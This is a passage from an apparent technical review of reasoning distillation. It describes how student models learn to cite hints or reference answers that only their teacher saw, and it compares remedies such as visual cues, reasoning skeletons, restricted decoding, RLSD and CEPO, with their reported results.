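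Reasoning traces with spurious references may be harder to judge if the model has stopped expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues warn that training models to suppress doubt could lead them to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. A reader would then see a firm claim about a reference solution and few signs that the model was unsure.

Long traces are also tiring to check. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate several kinds of trace on five-point scales. Fine-tuning on the long traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate students, but participants rated those traces least interpretable, at an average of 3.39, and rated the mental effort of reading them at 4.59. The study didn't include citations of missing material, so how often such citations mislead people is still unknown.

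## Ways to prevent spurious references

A student can't learn to cite hidden material from a teacher that never had any. When Tian and colleagues used a larger teacher with no hint, the word "hint" appeared in fewer than 1% of rollouts. Those students were also more accurate than the ones that learned from copies of themselves that had been given a hint. Averaged over seven tests of visual reasoning and understanding, the 2B student scored 46.9 versus 44.9, and the 8B student 63.9 versus 58.2. Training took about as long either way, roughly seven hours for the 2B student and nine for the 8B one on eight GPUs. When students train on finished traces, the equivalent is to have the teacher write them without seeing the answer, or at least to use one of the neutral requests that did little harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

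This doesn't help a developer who has no larger model, or whose teacher can't solve the problems unaided. The other remedies keep the hidden material but change its form, the way the teacher writes, or what the student learns from the teacher.

### Hints the student could work out for itself

Tian and colleagues' own method, ViCuR, gives the teacher visual cues instead of reasoning hints. For the problem about two crossing chords, the cue is only that one chord has segments x and 8 and the other has segments 4 and 6. It leaves out the theorem and the equation. The student has the same diagram and could read these lengths from it.

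Tian and colleagues prove that in the ideal case, where the image and question fully determine the cue, the mutual information between the cue and the teacher's next token, given the image and question, is zero. In practice, a model or a person writes the cue and chooses what to mention, so Tian and colleagues claim only that cues narrow the gap between teacher and student.

A cue can still give away the hard part of a problem. In ten attempts at the chord problem, the untrained 2B model was right five times. Its wrong attempts put 4 and x on the same chord, which gives 12 instead of 3, and the cue reveals that they are on different chords. The student trained with reasoning hints was right seven times, and the one trained with cues was right all ten times.

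ViCuR adds a small module at every fifth layer of the network to help the student find the same details in the image. The module collects information from the image into the first token of the input, where all later tokens can use it. It makes the 2B model 4.5% larger and the 8B model 5.8% larger. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, replacing reasoning hints with cues raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the 2B student and 4.4 for the 8B student. Adding only the module raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.1 points, and making both changes raised it by 4.8 and 4.7, so most of the benefit came from replacing the hints.

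Cues delayed citations but didn't stop them, as seen in the earlier counts. In the fifth epoch, "hint" still appeared in 3,264 of the 2B student's rollouts (19% fewer than with reasoning hints) and 2,424 of the 8B student's (35% fewer). The reduction in total mentions was larger, at 32% for the 2B student and 60% for the 8B student.

The spurious references probably persist because the teacher's prompt still labels the cue "[Hint]", and the student imitates the teacher's wording. An easy variation would be to include the same description in the teacher's prompt as an ordinary part of the question, with no label to copy. Nobody has published a test of this.

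Even with cues, self-distillation wasn't a good choice for these models. Cues raised the average scores to 46.1 and 59.4, but the 8B student had scored 60.8 before any training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no teacher, reached 48.5 and 65.4.

### Reasoning skeletons

Peng and colleagues leave the answer in the writer's prompt but ask for an outline first. Each step of the outline has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description without values, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". For the derivative problem, the outline might be to find the general derivative, substitute the given point, and check that no term is missing. The writer then expands the outline into a full trace, with the answer still in its prompt.

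All three anchoring scores fell relative to the ordinary prompt, lexical by 28%, trajectory by 30% and probabilistic by 22%, whereas the instructions to hide the answer had lowered some scores and raised another. Models sometimes skip the labels or put details of the answer into the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model to write in this format. Both of their judges rated its traces as much less answer-driven than ordinary ones (2.70 versus 3.56 from Claude Opus 4.6, and 3.04 versus 4.48 from GPT-5.4).

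Students trained on these traces kept more of their mathematical ability, but still lost much of it. Ordinary answer-conditioned traces had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 70.0 to 33.3. The model scored 40.0 with skeletons and 44.2 with the fine-tuned writer, which recovered about 11 of the 37 lost points.

On chat questions, skeletons did better than leaving the answer out. In a comparison on 16,000 examples, students scored 45.2 with answer-blind traces, 46.7 when the teacher wrote three and picked the best, and 48.2 with skeletons. The fine-tuned writer raised the score to 55.1, although its extra training may account for some of the gain. A polished answer to an open-ended question probably contains useful information that the teacher wouldn't produce again unaided, whereas the answer to a math problem is often a single number.

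Peng and colleagues did not count citations, so their results don't show whether skeletons prevent spurious references. The writer still has the answer and can still mention "the provided response". It could also cite the skeleton with a phrase like "following the outline", which would be spurious when repeated by a student that has no outline. The version with the fine-tuned writer should avoid this, since its students learn to write a skeleton themselves before they start reasoning.

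### Restricting the teacher's choice of tokens

Wu and colleagues let the teacher use its hint but limit the tokens it can write. (Confusingly, they and Peng and colleagues both call their methods SSR.) At every position, the software runs the same model twice on the same text, once with the hint in its prompt and once without. It discards every token to which the unhinted model gives a probability of 2% or less, then rescales the hinted model's probabilities for the tokens that remain. With T for the hinted probabilities and S for the unhinted ones, the new probability of an allowed token v is:

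T(v) / Σ T(u), summed over the tokens u with S(u) > 0.02

Suppose the model has written "f′(2) = 6(2)" (the numbers are invented) and its hint is to keep track of the constant term.

| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| "=" | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| "−" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| "hint" | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 |

The restriction removes "hint" because the unhinted model gives it a probability of only 1%. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60. The token "+" is still 18 times as likely as "=", as it was with the hint. Without the hint, the model would usually have made the mistake.

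The same rule blocks good ideas that the student rarely has. If the key substitution in a problem begins with a token to which the student assigns a 1% probability, the teacher can't write it. Such steps probably matter a lot on problems the model had never solved. The restriction cut phrase matches from 25.44 per trace to 0.02, but it also cut the share of correct continuations from 68.6% to 5.7%, perhaps because it blocked these steps. With 16 continuations per problem, the unrestricted teacher solved 93% of the problems at least once, while the restricted teacher solved 32%.

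The 2% limit is a compromise between more correct traces and fewer phrase matches. In a separate trial with one trace per problem, Wu and colleagues gave the teacher the solution without its final answer. A 10% limit resulted in 6 correct traces and 0.04 phrase matches per trace, a 2% limit in 31 correct traces and 0.16 matches, and a 0.1% limit in 119 correct traces and 2.0 matches.

Some citations pass because the rule checks each token separately. It would allow a four-token phrase in which every token has a probability of 3%, although the student would write the whole phrase less than once in a million attempts. Also, once a trace mentions a hint, even the unhinted model may assign the next mention a probability above 2%.

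To recover some of the lost problems, Wu and colleagues repeat the process on each failure:

1. The model summarizes a failed attempt, compares the summary with the reference solution, and writes a hint about what went wrong. It then screens the hint for details that give away too much.
2. The software measures the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted predictions at every position in the failed attempt. It picks one of the ten positions with the largest divergence at random.
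3. The model keeps the text up to that position and rewrites the rest under the restriction.
4. A checker marks the new answer. If it is wrong, the new attempt goes back to the first step, for at most four rounds.

Each problem gets 16 such chains, or at most 64 continuations. The share of problems solved rose from 30.5% after the first round to 52.8%, 59.4% and 74.6% over the next three. Giving one correction to each of 64 failed attempts solved only 51.8%, so it helps to diagnose each new mistake. The restart position also matters. In a first-round comparison, the method solved 60 problems when it restarted at points of large divergence, 38 when it restarted at random points, and 7 when the model started over from the problem.

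Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the successful traces and resumed reinforcement learning. At its best checkpoint, the model averaged 66.8% on three math competitions. The best checkpoints from other methods averaged 61.9% with continued reinforcement learning alone, 62.0% with ordinary answer-conditioned traces and 64.1% with solution-seeing self-distillation. The restricted traces covered 147 problems and the answer-conditioned ones covered all 197, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing citations. It is also unknown whether students trained on the restricted traces cite hints less often.

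When most spurious citations use the same phrase, deleting that phrase from finished traces takes far less work. This alone reduced Singh and colleagues' "ground truth" citations from a third of test cases to 3 in 2,000, but it misses any wording that nobody thought to search for.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

In self-distillation the student writes the text, so there are no finished traces to clean up before training. Shenfeld and colleagues instead ignore the difference between teacher and student on the first few tokens of each response. This suits openings such as "Based on the text...", because a student that training never makes more likely to start with "Based" will seldom reach "the text". They report that this suppresses the openings without lowering accuracy, but they call it a heuristic fix.

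Ignoring the first few tokens should do little to prevent citations in the middle of a trace, such as the ones in the statistics example. If a developer ignored the first 5 tokens of a 1,000-token rollout, the student could still learn to cite a reference solution at the other 995 positions. Ignoring more tokens would discard more of the useful training signal.

Excluding repeated and copied passages from the loss doesn't solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this reduced apparent citations only slightly, whereas penalizing the same passages removed most of them. Exclusion stops rewarding the student for writing a passage but doesn't discourage it from writing the passage again. The loss in these experiments also scored tokens that the student hadn't written, so the teacher could still make words like "agent" more likely elsewhere in the text.

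### Letting the verifier choose the direction

Yang and colleagues reduce the teacher's role much further. In their method, RLSD, the student writes eight rollouts for each problem, and a verifier's marks determine which ones become more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher, which is the same model with the correct answer in its prompt, adjusts only how much each token's probability changes.

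The adjustment starts from a ratio w. In a correct rollout, w is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and in an incorrect rollout it is the student's divided by the teacher's. The token's ordinary update is then multiplied by:

(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)

The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The weight λ is at most 0.5, so the multiplier always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. λ falls from 0.5 to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

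On the derivative problem, if the student writes "+" in a correct rollout, having given it a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gave it 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The clip lowers this to 1.2, and the first update is 10% larger than usual. If the student writes "=" in an incorrect rollout, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the token's penalty is 10% larger.

RLSD raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score on five tests of multimodal reasoning from 51.5% to 56.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 53.9% and self-distillation to 52.5%. The comparison with self-distillation is imperfect because its teacher received full reasoning traces, while the RLSD teacher received only final answers.

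### Does the method guarantee zero leakage?

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that their method can't leak, writing that "there exists no mathematical pathway" by which patterns from the hidden material could steer the updates. They give three reasons. First, tokens that only the teacher would write have zero probability under the student, so training never rewards them. Second, the verifier alone determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. Third, the clip limits how much the teacher can change the updates.

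The zero-probability argument fails in practice, because language models give almost no token a probability of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues use 256 problems per batch and eight rollouts per problem. If rollouts average 1,000 tokens and the student has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a citation at each token, a batch will contain about two citations on average. Tian and colleagues also trained only on tokens generated by the student in their self-distillation, and over half of their students' rollouts eventually mentioned a hint.

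The argument about the verifier is true of each token's update but not of their sum. A training step adds up the updates from all tokens, and changing their sizes changes the direction of the sum. Take two rollouts of equal length, one correct and one incorrect, that both contain "the reference answer says" in a similar context. Suppose the student gives this phrase, again treated as one token, a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.4.

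| | Ordinary update | Ratio w | Multiplier | Adjusted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the correct rollout | +1 | 400 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Phrase in the incorrect rollout | −1 | 0.0025 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total | 0 | | | +0.2 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the two updates cancel, as they should for a phrase that had no effect on the result. The adjustment doesn't change the sign of any token's update, but it still makes the phrase more likely, and only because the teacher had an answer in its prompt.

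The limit on size does hold, and it provides most of the protection. With self-distillation that scores only written tokens, the phrase would get log(400), or about 6, in each rollout, for a total of 12 instead of 0.2. The push also stops after 50 steps. This method should therefore produce very few citations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee there will be none. A count would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues published counts only for self-distillation and its variants.

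The method requires a verifier and one extra pass of the model over each rollout. More seriously, as Wu and colleagues point out, it can't learn from problems the student rarely solves. If all eight rollouts fail, there is no update for the teacher to adjust, and those are the problems many developers wanted hidden material for.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

*CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker et al., 2026) changes the ratio. It runs the teacher twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once with a wrong answer from one of the student's failed rollouts. In a correct rollout, w is a token's probability in the first run divided by its probability in the second. This is meant to give more credit to tokens that separate right answers from wrong ones, and to leave the credit for merely fluent tokens unchanged.

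This may also suppress stock phrases, although they don't claim that it does. Both prompts introduce the answer with "Here is a sample answer", so both versions of the teacher may be about equally likely to write "the sample answer says". If each gives the phrase a probability of 0.4, the ratio is 1 and the two updates in the table above cancel again. The updates wouldn't cancel on the answer after the phrase, where one teacher favors 14 and the other favors, say, 12. They would also cancel only partly on the phrase itself if the teacher were more likely to mention the sample when it was wrong, in order to dispute it.

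Heakl and colleagues repeat the claim that the method is free of leakage, meaning that its update contains no sum over the whole vocabulary weighted by the hidden answer. Tian and colleagues' self-distillation also meets that condition, so meeting it doesn't rule out spurious references. Heakl and colleagues cite falling accuracy as evidence of leakage in other methods, but they did not count citations for any method.

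After 50 steps on geometry problems, CEPO averaged 43.4% on five tests with a 2B model and 60.6% with a 4B model, compared with 41.2% and 57.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But CEPO's learning rate was five times that of every other method, which could explain some or all of the difference. RLSD did less well here than in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. It reached 58.5% with the 4B model, but with the 2B model its five scores average 41.0%, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. (The published table gives that average as 40.05%, apparently by mistake.) CEPO's second teacher pass adds little time. Its full run took 6 hours 34 minutes, compared with 5 hours 58 minutes for ordinary reinforcement learning.

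### The remedies compared

None of these studies checked whether a remedy reduces memorized content. Researchers could check this by applying Lu and colleagues' membership test to students trained with and without each remedy. Until someone does, the entries in the table's fourth column are only expectations based on how each method works.

| Remedy | Open citations | Early answers or anchoring | Memorized content (expected) | Cost | Evidence |
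|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger teacher, no hidden material | "Hint" in under 1% of rollouts | Not measured | No reference to memorize | A larger model | Counts for two students |
| Answer-blind traces | Not counted, but nothing to cite | Early answers in 26.6% of traces instead of 47.4% | No reference to memorize | Few traces from hard problems | Accuracy of eight models |
| Visual cues (Tian and colleagues) | Affected rollouts down 19% and 35% | Not measured | Less, since the image contains the cue | Writing the cues, about 5% more parameters | Counts for two students |
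| Reasoning skeletons (Peng and colleagues) | Not counted | Anchoring down 22% to 30% | Little change | An extra writing stage, ideally a fine-tuned writer | Accuracy of four models |
| Restricted decoding with refinement (Wu and colleagues) | 0.015 per training trace instead of 26.35 | Probabilistic anchoring 6.6% instead of 13.6% | Little change | Up to 64 continuations per problem, a quarter of problems still unsolved | Accuracy of two models, no citation counts for students |
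| Deleting stock phrases (Singh and colleagues) | 0.15% of test cases instead of 33.9% | Not measured | Little change | Very little, but misses unlisted wording | One small student, one run |
| Ignoring the first tokens (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Fewer stock openings, no rate given | Not measured | Little change | Very little | A brief report without figures |
| Penalizing repeated and copied passages (Li and colleagues) | 6.7% of responses instead of 82.7% | Not measured | Unclear | Careful tuning, since results vary widely with the settings | Counts for one student |
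| Verifier sets the sign (Yang and colleagues) | Not counted, few expected | Not measured | Much less | A verifier, no help when every rollout fails | Accuracy of three models across two papers |
| Right and wrong answers compared (Heakl and colleagues) | Not counted, few expected | Not measured | Much less | As above, plus a second teacher pass | Accuracy of two models, at a higher learning rate |
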